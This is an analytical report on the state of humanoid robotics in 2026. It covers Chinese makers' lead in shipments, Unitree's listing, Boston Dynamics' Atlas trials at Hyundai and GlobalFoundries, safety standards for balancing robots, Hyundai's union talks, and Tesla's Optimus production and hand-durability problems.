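**Galbot** tested its heavy-duty S1 on a production line at CATL, the Chinese battery maker, in March. Counterpoint's English release calls this "successful testing", but the Chinese text, reproduced in 杨 (2026), *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, uses a stronger term, meaning that the robot passed acceptance. Acceptance normally means that the customer has checked the machine against agreed requirements. Neither version says how many robots CATL was using.

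These accounts also don't include productivity measures, such as the number of tablets or parts handled per hour, the error rate, or how often a person had to step in. China has more humanoids in factories, but the results reported so far for a few American robots (Figure AI's at BMW and Apollo at Mercedes-Benz) are more informative, though incomplete.

Two of the three best Chinese examples, the G2 and the S1, roll on wheels, so they support the case for a humanlike upper body in factory work but not for legs.

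Even wheeled humanoids have to compete with ordinary robot arms, which can use the same kind of AI. IDC estimated that Chinese industry spent about 5.74 billion yuan in 2025 on robots that can perceive their surroundings and adjust their actions. About 3.62 billion yuan of that, or 63%, went to systems built on conventional industrial robots, and the rest went to humanoids and all other designs.

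### Why is China so far ahead?

China's suppliers are probably its biggest advantage. More than half of the 100 key suppliers of parts such as reducers, motors and 3D cameras are Chinese, according to *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). Actuators make up most of the material cost of a humanoid, so a maker that can buy them nearby, from several competing firms, can build robots more cheaply. It can also change a design faster, because a replacement part may arrive in days. Chinese companies were already making similar motors and sensors in huge numbers for electric cars, drones and factory machinery.

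Cheap parts allow low prices, which attract customers who would never consider a $130,000 Atlas. A university can buy several Unitree G1s for its students, and an events company can recover the cost of a small robot by renting it out. Koetsier reported that IDC's average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. But IDC's 2025 totals of $440 million and about 18,000 robots imply an average of about $24,000. The average can rise when customers choose bigger robots, even if each model gets cheaper, so it is a poor measure of how fast prices are falling.

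**State support** covers both supply and demand. The Communist Party's plan for 2026 to 2030 includes humanoids, and IDC credits local governments, industrial parks and state-owned companies with building test centers and buying robots, according to Yicai. Investors have followed, and by early 2026 China was attracting nearly half of the world's venture funding for the sector, Stanciuc reported.

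This government support makes the sales figures harder to interpret. A local government may order robots for a data collection center because it wants a robot industry in its city, whether or not the robots earn anything. Shipments could fall quickly if such budgets shrank. But early government orders have helped other industries grow large enough to make products private customers could afford, and the share of robot shipments going to research, performances and government centers is already falling.

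Finally, China has strong **home demand**. Chinese customers bought between 78% and 85% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and China has more factories to try them in than any other country. TechRepublic described a possible feedback loop in which makers use experience from working robots to improve the next design. The loop should be weaker than the shipment totals suggest, because most of the robots are not doing factory work.

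### What did Unitree's stock market listing show?

Unitree listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's STAR Market, a section for technology companies, in the summer of 2026. In the first nine months of the year, its revenue rose 56% from a year earlier to 1.817 billion yuan (about $270 million), and it made a net profit of 387 million yuan, Global Times reported. That profit was about 21% of revenue, while Boston Dynamics was still losing money.

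This is good evidence that a company can profit from selling humanoids before they are ready for most factory jobs. Unitree also sells four-legged robots, so not all the profit comes from humanoids. Its humanoid shipments grew much faster than its revenue. Smart Analytics Global estimated that shipments rose 170% in the first half, while Xinhua put revenue growth at 48.54%. Unitree was probably selling more of its cheaper models, which it can't keep doing indefinitely without hurting its margins.

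By August 27, Unitree's market value had fallen by nearly 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, according to a Yicai headline. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told Xinhua that the listing would move the industry from hype to being judged on profit. Unitree does better on that measure than most, but the fall in its shares suggests that early buyers expected far more than its present business could justify.

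### Can Chinese makers sell humanoids in the United States?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to authorize devices that give off radio signals before companies can import or sell them in the United States. Companies can still sell foreign-made models that already have this authorization. Recent restrictions generally prevent new foreign-made advanced robots from getting it, TechRepublic reported in August. The FCC can still grant conditional approvals.

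The rule covers robots made abroad in general, so it could also affect South Korean or European makers. Atlas should have less trouble because Boston Dynamics builds it in Boston.

The restrictions can do only limited damage to the Chinese lead for now, because all foreign countries, including the United States, together bought only a few thousand Chinese humanoids in the first half of 2026. The effect should grow as the currently approved models become outdated. American laboratories that rely on cheap Unitree robots would then have to pay more for research machines, and American factories would have fewer robots to choose from. The rule therefore protects Tesla, Figure and Boston Dynamics in the American market more than it weakens AgiBot or Unitree, which can keep growing through sales in China.

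## How far has Atlas got since the show?

Atlas is too rare to appear in those shipment rankings, so Hyundai's plans are a better measure of its progress. In October 2025, before CES, the older prototype sorted roof racks for the assembly line at the Metaplant, Hyundai's electric-car plant near Savannah, Georgia, while a crew from CBS's *60 Minutes* filmed it. According to The Robot Report, the plant had nearly 1,500 employees and more than 1,000 industrial robots, and some of the workers watched Atlas practice without human help. Zack Jackowski, then in charge of Atlas, told the program that the robot had never done real work outside the laboratory before.

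Boston Dynamics has since called this a "completed deployment", which seems generous, because "deployment" usually means that a robot has taken over a job for a customer. According to the summary of CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*, the robot was still learning, and the company invited the crew to watch. The accounts of the trial don't include its length, the robot's speed or its error rate. The trial is still better evidence than a laboratory video, since the parts and the building were Hyundai's.

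### How many robots has Boston Dynamics built?

Boston Dynamics was building the product version of Atlas by April, according to ASME, the American engineering society. The company has apparently never published how many it has built. A Hyundai photograph from September shows more than one Atlas carrying parts in Georgia, and a film released that month shows at least two working around the same car. Both images are consistent with a total of a handful of robots or several dozen.

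All the Atlas robots built in 2026 were to go to Hyundai's training center, RMAC, and to Google DeepMind. Boston Dynamics described its deployments for the year as "fully committed", but that does not necessarily show strong demand, because Hyundai controls the company, DeepMind is its research partner, and a small enough production run can sell out without it. Hyundai has shown its robots at work, while DeepMind has not said how many it has received.

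Robotics Press' *NVIDIA works with global robotics leaders to make physical AI a reality*, a less reliable source, predicted that neither site would have public performance data until late 2026 or 2027. It contrasted this with Agility Robotics, which had seven Digit robots in regular use at a Toyota plant in Canada after a year-long pilot. Seven is a small number, but an outside customer chose to keep them after the pilot.

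Boston Dynamics has also prepared to build more robots itself. In June it announced a 323,000-square-foot building in Waltham, the Boston suburb where it has its headquarters, to replace three nearby sites. It plans to spend $100 million on the building and expects to create 1,250 jobs by 2033. Massachusetts awarded it $25 million toward the project. The building will serve Spot and Stretch as well as Atlas, so the plans don't show how many humanoids the company expects to make there.

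### Who runs Boston Dynamics now?

Robert Playter presented the new Atlas in January as chief executive of Boston Dynamics. Robotics Press later reported that the company was between chief executives and identified Amanda McMaster as its interim leader. It gave McMaster's title as "interim CFO", which probably means that the chief financial officer was acting as chief executive.

Jackowski has moved up from running the Atlas program to chief product and technology officer, which gives the company some continuity it needs after losing its former technology chief to DeepMind. A change of leader matters less to Atlas in the near term than it would to a robot from an independent start-up, because Hyundai supplies the money, the first factory and most of the planned orders.

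### What happens at RMAC?

RMAC stands on the grounds of the Georgia plant. It began pilot operations in June and full operation on September 22, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). Hyundai has arranged car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches there much as on a production site. Atlas can drop a part or block an aisle there without delaying production.

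Trainers steer the robots by teleoperation, according to 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). A photograph of Atlas carrying a part at RMAC therefore doesn't show whether a person or software was choosing its movements.

Atlas practices two main jobs there, sorting parts into assembly order and preparing materials for delivery to the line. A film Hyundai made with Bloomberg Media Studios also shows heavier work. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes a scene in which Atlas bends down beside a car, grips a wheel and tire with both arms and lifts them while researchers next to it check their monitors. The film is promotional, so it is better evidence of what Hyundai wants Atlas to do than of how often the robot succeeds.

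Boston Dynamics also said in the film that it had cut the cost of some components by 60% to 80% in turning the prototype into a product. The effect on the robot's total cost depends on which components these are. If they made up half the original cost, the total would fall by 30% to 40%.

### When is a task ready for the factory?

Hyundai says it checks Atlas's performance at RMAC before sending the robot to a production line, but has not published the speed or error rate Atlas must achieve on a task.

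Showing that a robot rarely makes mistakes takes many trials. As a rule of thumb, it has to handle about 3,000 parts without a mistake before its owner can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. That would take about 42 hours at 72 parts an hour, the rate reported for Figure AI's robot at BMW, and longer if the robot made even one mistake.

Falls should be much rarer than sorting errors, so testing for them takes longer. To be equally confident that Atlas falls less than once in 1,000 hours, Hyundai would need 3,000 hours without a fall. One robot working 16 hours a day would take more than six months, but ten robots could do it in 19 days. This is a good reason to send a whole fleet to RMAC before any robots go to the line, and to have a bigger building.

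A test at RMAC also applies only to the conditions Hyundai reproduces there. In a real plant, suppliers change their packaging and drivers leave carts in the wrong place, so Atlas will probably need a further trial beside the working line.

### Why does parts sequencing come first?

Sequencing happens before parts reach the assembly line, so there is usually a small stock of filled racks between the robot and the cars. If Atlas stops for two minutes, the line can draw on that stock. In assembly, the car keeps moving while the robot works on it, so a two-minute stop could hold up everyone further along.

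Sequencing mistakes are also easier to correct, because someone can scan a rack and swap a wrong part before it leaves the area. During assembly, a badly fitted part may be hidden behind a panel by the time anyone notices, and a robot that pushes too hard can damage the car. Sequencing also avoids most of the clips, cables and seals that robot hands still struggle with.

The Metaplant has already automated much of the easier work. Hansen (2026) reports in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* that many steps in building a car there happen with no person in sight, but people still have crucial roles. Atlas is aimed at the jobs that ordinary robots have not been able to do, and sequencing is among the simplest of those.

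When Hansen's newspaper toured the plant in May, Hyundai was also preparing to add a second shift and a second production line. A second shift would strengthen the case for Atlas, because the robot's cost per hour depends heavily on how long it works each day.

### Which dates and quantities have moved?

The main dates have held so far, although the most important ones are still more than a year away.

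| Plan in January 2026 | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start production immediately | Under way by April; no published total |
| Send fleets to RMAC and DeepMind in 2026 | Robots training at RMAC; no published number for either recipient |
| Add customers in early 2027 | GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, due to start tests then |
| Parts sequencing in Georgia by 2028 | Unchanged; Kia's Georgia plant to follow in 2029 |
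| Parts assembly by 2030 | Unchanged |
| "Tens of thousands" of robots in Hyundai's factories | About 25,000 over the next few years |
| US factory able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028 | Still at the planning stage in September |

The clearest delay is to RMAC's expansion. In August, Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, told investors that the center would grow more than tenfold by the end of the year, WardsAuto reported. By September, the plan was to construct a separate building in 2027, about ten times the size of the present one. Muñoz may have meant only that the work would begin in 2026. If not, the expansion has slipped by at least several months, which leaves less time to train robots for 2028.

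The figure of 25,000 robots is more precise than January's "tens of thousands" and is near the bottom of that range. It came from investor materials for a session hosted by JPMorgan Chase. Lee specifies that the robots will go to Hyundai and Kia factories worldwide. FOX 13 News' *Hyundai to send 25,000 Atlas robots to the US* also describes deployment across both companies' factories, although its headline implies that all the robots are going to American plants. Kia's chief executive, Song Ho-sung, gave the 2029 date for Kia's plant in Georgia.

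Reports about the robot factory also conflict. Some give its capacity as 30,000 Atlases a year, but Boston Dynamics' January announcement said only "robots", and WardsAuto says the plant will make humanoids and other machines. The Korea Daily wrote in October that Hyundai had already built it. This is probably a mistake, since a Hyundai official had told Lee nine days earlier that the group was still planning it.

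Hyundai aims for its factory to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, but WardsAuto reported that American production would begin that year. A new plant normally takes months or years to reach full output, so Hyundai could open it on time and still make far fewer than 30,000 robots in 2028. Parts suppliers also have to be ready, and Hyundai wants the main components ready for mass production in 2027, according to *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* (권, 2026).

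If the factory reached full output and made only Atlases, it could supply all 25,000 robots in ten months. Replacing them every five years would take 5,000 robots a year, a sixth of the factory's capacity. Hyundai will therefore need outside customers, or many more jobs for Atlas in its own plants, to keep it busy.

### Has Atlas started work in a chip factory?

On November 17, Boston Dynamics announced that GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, would test Atlas at its plants. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026) gives the starting date as early 2027. Contrary to some November headlines, Atlas has not yet started work in a chip factory. A photo caption in The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) describes the tests as under way, but the article's text says they will begin next year.

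GlobalFoundries is the first company outside the car industry to agree to test Atlas. It and Boston Dynamics will look for suitable tasks, work out what Atlas would need before it could be deployed, and begin training it on a few jobs. They have not disclosed the tasks or the number of robots, according to 凤凰网's *波士顿动力人形机器人首次进入半导体制造领域，Atlas明年在格罗方德工厂测试* (2026). This is a weaker commitment than an order, because GlobalFoundries could decide that no tasks are suitable.

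The four-legged Spot is much further along at the same company. GlobalFoundries has used it in Vermont for more than four years. Since April, two Spots in Singapore have walked about 900 km and made more than 90,000 inspections, roughly 200 a day each, in the service area beneath the production floor. They have completed 99% of their missions. GlobalFoundries also plans to use Spot in New York and Dresden.

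Spot's record is evidence that Boston Dynamics can keep a walking robot running in a working factory for years. It is weaker evidence about Atlas, because Spot mostly inspects equipment, while Atlas would have to handle it. A chip plant also has expensive machines and strict cleanliness rules, so a dropped tool or a fall could cost far more there than in a parts warehouse.

Boston Dynamics is talking to other companies in aerospace, food and drink, logistics and life sciences, many of which already use Spot or Stretch. These existing customers may be its best route to selling Atlas outside Hyundai, since they already know how the company handles repairs and software.

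### What do safety rules require of a walking robot?

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. It requires whoever sets up the robot to assess and reduce the risks of the particular job, but it doesn't require a fence. The same Atlas might therefore be acceptable in a quiet storeroom but not beside a crowded line. US federal law has no detailed rules for humanoids, but it requires employers to protect workers from recognized hazards.

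One way to run Atlas without a fence is to make it slow or stop before anyone can reach it. Safety engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 meters a second. If Atlas needed 1.5 seconds to detect someone, stop and settle into a stable position, that person could walk 2.4 meters in the meantime. Atlas would have to start reacting at that distance, plus a margin for its own movement and sensor errors.

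Boston Dynamics has described a warning zone that begins two meters from Atlas and an inner zone that begins at one meter, where the robot starts to make itself safe. A person walking at 1.6 meters a second covers the last meter in about 0.6 seconds. The inner zone can therefore protect someone walking straight toward the robot only if Atlas has already paused at two meters or can become safe within that time.

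Stopping is also harder for a robot that has to balance. An emergency stop on an ordinary robot arm can cut the power to its motors, and brakes then hold the arm still. Before Atlas can safely switch off, it has to put down its load and crouch or sit, with its balancing software still working.

Atlas is 1.9 meters tall, so if it fell, its head could land almost that far from its feet, and an outstretched arm could reach further. A person standing one meter away could be hit by the 90 kg robot and whatever it was carrying. The risk assessment has to cover falls caused by a broken joint or an oily floor, even when Atlas has detected everyone nearby.

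The parts of the system that protect people also have to be unusually reliable. A factory can tolerate an AI model that picks up the wrong part in 4% of attempts, but a common requirement for safety functions on industrial robots is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That is hard to prove for a neural network trained on demonstrations, so manufacturers normally use separate sensors and simpler software that can override it.

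Existing safety standards are mostly written for robots that stay upright when they stop. In 2025 an international working group was drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. Until such a standard is in force, a manufacturer has to do more of the work of showing that its robot is safe, which takes time and gives customers less to compare. Boston Dynamics didn't mention certification to any standard in its January announcement of Atlas.

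### What do Hyundai's workers want?

The unveiling of the new Atlas in January surprised many of Hyundai's employees, according to Carscoops. The company's South Korean union responded that no robot would take on a role without the workers' agreement. Its members also worried that, because production workers earn an hourly wage, a robot that took over part of a shift could cut their income even if nobody lost a job. The union asked Hyundai to replace hourly pay with a fixed salary.

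Robots were one issue in this year's talks, along with the union's demands for higher bonuses and a later retirement age. 양 (2026) reported in *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%* that 86.65% of the union's 39,668 members voted on June 24 to authorize a strike. The next day, Lee (2026) described the union in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* as ready to use the threat of a strike to win job protections against Atlas.

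The union held 15 strikes between July 13 and August 21, totaling 60 hours. The last, an eight-hour walkout, was its first full strike in ten years. Industry sources estimated that Hyundai lost about 55,200 vehicles in production, worth more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

*현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists the main disputes as pay, bonuses, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, and doesn't mention robots, so "the strike against robots" is too simple a description. The strikes did show how expensive it could be for Hyundai to bring Atlas into its Korean plants against the union's wishes.

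Hyundai and the union reached a provisional agreement on August 25. It raised base pay by 100,000 won a month and included large bonuses. Hyundai also promised to hire 500 technical workers by the end of 2028, and the retirement age will rise from 60 to as high as 65 if the law changes. Hyundai agreed to share information about its new technology projects and to respond to changes in the industry jointly with the union. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the two sides will discuss employment when Hyundai introduces new businesses.

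The published terms don't give the union a veto over robots or switch workers to fixed salaries. The duty to discuss jobs helps the union, which will hear about plans earlier and can organize against them, but Hyundai can still go ahead. According to Hyundai, the union accepted in return that robotics was essential to the company's survival.

권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, saw the settlement as an exchange of job security for automation. The security is modest, since the 500 new workers equal little more than 1% of the union's membership and will partly fill gaps in the existing workforce. The deal also had limited support, passing with 61.55% of the votes cast but only 48.4% of all members, far fewer than had backed the strike.

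Kia's union has asked for a dedicated body to protect workers' rights as AI spreads, 凤凰网 reported in October. The union is asking for a permanent role in decisions about AI rather than compensation after each one.

Hyundai's vice chair, Jang Jae-hoon, has responded to fears of job losses by saying that people will still have to operate, train and maintain the robots. This is true, and RMAC's trainers already do such work, but there may be far fewer of these jobs than the robots replace. If each of the 25,000 robots did one person's work and one technician looked after ten of them, Hyundai would need 2,500 technicians for work that had taken 25,000 people. The new jobs might also require different skills or be in another country. Hyundai could still avoid dismissals by hiring fewer people as older workers retire, or by making more cars, but Jang didn't promise either in his reply.

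The Korean agreement doesn't cover the workers in Georgia, and Hyundai has not published a date for sending robots to its Korean plants. The union will probably have several more rounds of pay talks before the robots arrive, and by then both sides should know from Atlas's use in Georgia how many people it replaces.

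## How far has Tesla got with Optimus?

Tesla, like Hyundai, is trying out its humanoid in its own buildings first, but it started high-volume production much sooner. On October 21, 2026, the company announced that it had begun making Optimus on a new line in Fremont, California. On an investor call that day, Elon Musk said the robot's hands, durability and AI still needed work. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that outside customers would get their first robots around the end of 2027.

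A delay matters more to Tesla than it would to most carmakers. Musk has promised that Optimus will one day make up 80% of the company's value (Fortune, 2026), but Tesla still makes its money from cars.

### Which promises has Tesla kept?

Musk's early dates for Optimus slipped by about a year at a time. In April 2024 he said the robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and would reach other companies in 2025. Morris (2024) reported that by July Musk had moved both dates back a year.

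Accounts of Musk's Optimus forecast for 2025 differ. Fortune (2025) put it at "thousands" of robots, Hawkins, in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, at 5,000, and UNN at about 10,000. Tesla fell short of all three figures. Research firms estimate that it shipped or installed between 150 and about 800 robots that year. According to Electrek, Musk acknowledged in January 2026 that none of the robots was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

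In April 2025, Musk told investors that China's export controls on rare-earth materials, which Tesla needs for Optimus's motors, were holding up production. Milan Kovac, who ran the Optimus program, left that role in June.

| Promise | When Musk or Tesla made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of robots built in 2025, many of them working in Tesla's factories | By January 2025 | Missed |
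| Optimus 3 unveiled in the first quarter of 2026 | January 2026 | Missed; in April Musk moved it to about the middle of the year |
| First production line running before the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Kept; early production under way by October |
| Robots useful outside Tesla during 2027 | April 2026 | First deliveries expected around the end of 2027 |
| A million robots a year in less than five years | 2025 | Still possible; at least a year away |

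Musk said Optimus 3 was being unveiled late because competitors study every frame of Tesla's videos and copy what they can. That may be true, but Tesla had also postponed finalizing the robot's design to early 2026, according to Particle News, so it may not have had a finished robot to show. *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from the blog New Market Pitch, reports that Tesla displayed the new design at a Shanghai trade fair in March. In April, Musk still described the unveiling as a future event, so the Shanghai display can't have been the launch he had promised.

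Tesla deserves credit for starting production. In April, Musk said it would begin in late July or August, according to TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026), and Tesla seems to have come close to that schedule. The lines were still under construction in July, when Tesla published its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* noted that Tesla had dropped the phrase "mass production" from the update. Three months later, Tesla reported its first humanoids built to its quality standard for volume production.

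### How many robots is Tesla making?

Tesla's October report gave no output, order or revenue figures for Optimus, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), and the table of factory capacity has only a dash beside the robot's name.

*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes the best available estimate of Optimus production, from a September report by the technology publication The Information. According to the report, Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter, while it was testing production in small batches, and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a continuous automated line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

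If Tesla averaged 300 a week from the beginning of August, it had built about 5,400 robots by early December, close to the number Musk had forecast for 2025, but a year late. About 2,600 of those would have been built in August and September, enough for fourth place in Counterpoint's worldwide ranking for the third quarter, but Tesla isn't in the top five. The most likely reason is that Counterpoint counts robots sent to customers, and Tesla kept nearly all of its own, but output may have been lower than The Information's sources believed.

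The two accounts also describe the robots differently. Tesla wrote in October that its process was already good enough to make a commercial product, although the hardware and the process would still change. The Information reported that the robots coming off the line were not the version Tesla plans to sell, which has to pass stricter durability tests. Both can be true, since an accurately built robot can still wear out too soon.

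The Fremont line should eventually make about 20,000 robots a week, or a million a year. By comparison, Tesla delivered about 1.74 million cars in the year to September. According to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026), Musk said the "vast majority" of the line was in place but that reaching the full rate would take "a year, maybe longer". Even the goal of 1,000 a week would amount to 52,000 robots over a year, well above the 30,000 a year Hyundai plans for 2028. Tesla would then have to increase its output twentyfold to reach the full rate.

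The supply of parts is the main reason to expect Optimus production to rise slowly. A new car can use wheels, mirrors and windows from companies that already make them, but Musk says Optimus has no existing supply chain. The robot has about 10,000 unique parts, and Tesla can build it only as fast as it can get the scarcest one. If each part independently had a 99.99% chance of being available in a given week, Tesla would have all 10,000 in only about 37% of weeks. Keeping spare parts helps, but the design is still changing, and a revision can turn them into scrap.

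Consistent with this, The Information reported that some suppliers could not maintain quality at higher volumes and that some parts did not line up during assembly.

Musk gave much the same timetable in early December, saying Tesla could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). Hale (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that he didn't say how many robots that meant. "Large-scale" could mean 2,000 a week or 20,000, so it will be easy for Tesla to claim it kept the promise.

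Tesla is also building a second Optimus factory in Texas, and production is due to start around summer 2027. On the July call, the company gave the plant a target of 10 million robots a year, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That would be about 200 times the rate at which all makers worldwide shipped humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, and nobody has shown that there are buyers for that many.

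### Why is the hand so hard to make?

On the October call, an Optimus engineer said the hand was one of the hardest pieces of hardware, along with custom gears that were not yet reliable enough. Musk agreed that the hand was the main problem. 易 says the design of most of the robot's other mechanical and electrical systems is stabilizing.

The latest Optimus hand has 22 degrees of freedom, slightly fewer than a human hand, and the two hands together use 50 actuators, according to New Market Pitch. Tesla is trying to fit nearly as many moving units into a pair of hands and forearms as Boston Dynamics needs for an entire Atlas.

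Musk described a conflict between softness and toughness. A hard fingertip concentrates its force on one small spot of an egg, while a soft one flattens against the shell, which spreads the force and improves the grip. But soft materials tear and wear away faster, especially against sharp metal edges. Thicker padding lasts longer but blurs the signals from any touch sensors underneath. Human skin also tears and wears away, but it can heal, unlike a robot's fingertips.

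Engineers could treat the skin as a consumable and replace it every few weeks. The gears inside are harder to replace, and small gears are weak. If every dimension of a gear is halved, each tooth has a quarter of the cross-section and sits half as far from the center, so the gear can carry only about an eighth of the turning force.

A fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle that presses with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-liter bottle of water, puts a turning force of 1.6 newton-meters on the knuckle. A gear there with a radius of 5 mm would have to withstand 320 newtons at its teeth, roughly the weight of a nine-year-old child on a piece of metal about a millimeter thick. A knock against a car body can briefly multiply that load. Designers can put the motors in the forearm, where there is more room, and pull the fingers with cables, but cables stretch and fray.

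The hand also has to do this often. A robot working 22 hours a day at 72 parts an hour, the rate reported for Figure AI's robot at BMW, would close its hand about 580,000 times a year. Musk said one of Tesla's tasks was to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use.

According to a 2025 report by the Chinese publication LatePost, relayed by the aggregator Particle News, a source in Tesla's supply chain said that earlier Optimus hands used to practice parcel sorting lasted about six weeks and cost more than $6,000 each. Replacing both hands at that rate would cost about $104,000 a year for each robot, several times the price Musk hopes to charge for a whole Optimus. The hands would cost about $50 an hour if the robot worked single shifts, which is more than a car worker's wage, or about $13 an hour if it worked 22 hours a day for those six weeks.

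Tesla has redesigned the hand since then, and larger production volumes should make it cheaper. But durability matters more than price. A $6,000 hand that lasted a year of nearly continuous work would add only about 75 cents to the robot's hourly cost.

Some of this difficulty comes from Tesla's own choice. Musk insists that Optimus needs at least human-level dexterity, yet its first outside customers are to use it for industrial work that is dangerous, repetitive or runs around the clock. A simpler, tougher gripper could do many of those jobs, as it does on some competing robots. Tesla would presumably answer that a robot with such a gripper could never sell a million units a year. That is probably right, but it means Tesla's first sales depend on solving the hardest version of the problem.

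### What are the robots doing now?

The Information reported that Tesla uses most of its Optimus robots for testing, training and data collection. A smaller number work in its factories, in closely controlled areas with people supervising. Engineers have programmed them for particular tasks, so they are a long way from being general-purpose workers.

Tesla also uses Optimus for promotion. A photograph in KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* shows one of the robots at the launch of a Tesla car in Mumbai in April.

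Tesla plans to keep its first robots in-house, so a lack of outside customers is not by itself a sign that the program is failing. The company wrote in July that these robots would go to its "Optimus Academy", the planned practice fleet of 10,000 to 20,000 robots. Tesla has millions of cars on the road to collect driving data but no comparable fleet of robots. Building 10,000 would take about eight months at 300 a week, or about ten weeks at 1,000 a week.

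However, the Academy depends on how long the hands last. If they still wore out every six weeks, a fleet of 10,000 robots would go through about $1 billion worth of hands a year, close to a tenth of what Tesla now spends on research and development. Robots that spend much of their time waiting for repairs also collect less data.

Musk told investors that Tesla was also still working through problems with the design of the robot's AI. As evidence of progress, he promised that within a month or two Tesla would show a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance, and he complained that many rivals' demonstrations were scripted routines. The video, due by about December 21, had apparently not appeared by early December.

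When it does appear, the choice of task will matter more than the result. In a convincing video, someone from outside Tesla would choose the objects and the instruction, the footage would have no cuts, and Tesla would state whether anyone was steering the robot. An Optimus that folds one shirt well could have practiced on that shirt thousands of times, and viewers could not tell.

The timetable for homes looks even less certain. In January Musk was aiming to sell Optimus to consumers by the end of 2027, New Market Pitch reports. Tesla now expects to deliver its first robots to industrial customers at about that time. Selling to households in the same few weeks would leave it no time to learn from those customers. Musk also told investors in October not to expect large sales in 2027, according to 易.

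### Is building so many robots early an advantage?

Tesla could afford to replace Optimus's hands if the design proved wrong. It had about $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Fitting two new hands to each of 20,000 robots, at $6,000 a hand, would cost $240 million, or about half a percent of that. In the third quarter, Tesla spent $4.7 billion on factories and equipment, more than the roughly $3.4 billion at which SoftBank's contract valued all of Boston Dynamics. Only part of Tesla's spending is for robots, but few humanoid makers could spend at close to this rate.

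Tesla also has more manufacturing experience than its robot rivals, having delivered more than 10 million cars. It designs its own motors and chips, so it can change a part without waiting for a supplier to update it. Its newest computing center in Texas trains AI for both cars and robots, so Tesla doesn't have to recover the center's cost from robots alone, as a company that sells only robots would.

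These advantages have limits. Tesla's next chip, AI5, is due in Optimus around April 2027, but the company's own chip plant in Austin is at an early stage, so other manufacturers will have to make AI5 for now. Designing motors in-house didn't protect Tesla from China's restrictions on the materials inside them. The car business is also contributing less, as operating profit in the third quarter fell 56% from a year earlier, to $718 million. Tesla has enough cash that it could continue for years at that level of profit, but its shareholders might lose patience sooner.

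The main objection is that having many robots does not put Tesla ahead if their hands and software are still changing. A car factory that starts production too early can still repair and sell its cars, but Tesla's early robots may need new hands, new computers and possibly new gears before any customer would accept them. Redesigning the hand also makes existing training data somewhat less useful, because for gripping, a robot with a new hand is in effect a different robot.

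I think early production is still a reasonable gamble for a company with this much money. Engineers find assembly problems by building robots, and a few hundred robots a week will expose weak gears much faster than a few dozen would. Boston Dynamics can't test for rare failures as quickly with a small fleet. But Tesla benefits only if it can fix the faults without changing the design much. If the hand needs a fundamentally different approach, Tesla will have spent heavily on a production line for the wrong robot.

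Outsiders can't tell which is happening, because Tesla doesn't publish how long the hands last or how much work the robots do. A record of hours worked, parts moved and interventions at one workstation would be better evidence of progress than a weekly production figure.

### How do Figure and XPeng compare?

The American start-up Figure AI has published more of that kind of evidence from far fewer robots. After an 11-month trial at a BMW factory, it released data on hours, parts and cars. Tesla has not released such data even for its own plants. Figure's output is much smaller, though. At the rate The Information reported, Tesla would build as many humanoids in about a month as IDC says all makers outside China shipped in the first half of 2026.

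The Chinese carmaker XPeng resembles Tesla more closely, because it also develops its technology in-house and can test its robots in its own plants. Musk said in October that nobody was close to Tesla, but Lambert thought XPeng and Boston Dynamics looked at least as far along and faced the same problems with hands, durability and AI.

XPeng has not shown a lead in numbers either. It was outside Counterpoint's top five in the first half of 2026 and again in the third quarter, so it shipped fewer than about 650 humanoids in the first half and fewer than about 800 in the third quarter. XPeng's total, like Tesla's, could leave out robots it kept for itself. Tesla has probably built more humanoids than Figure and XPeng combined, but of the three, only Figure has a detailed public record of factory work.
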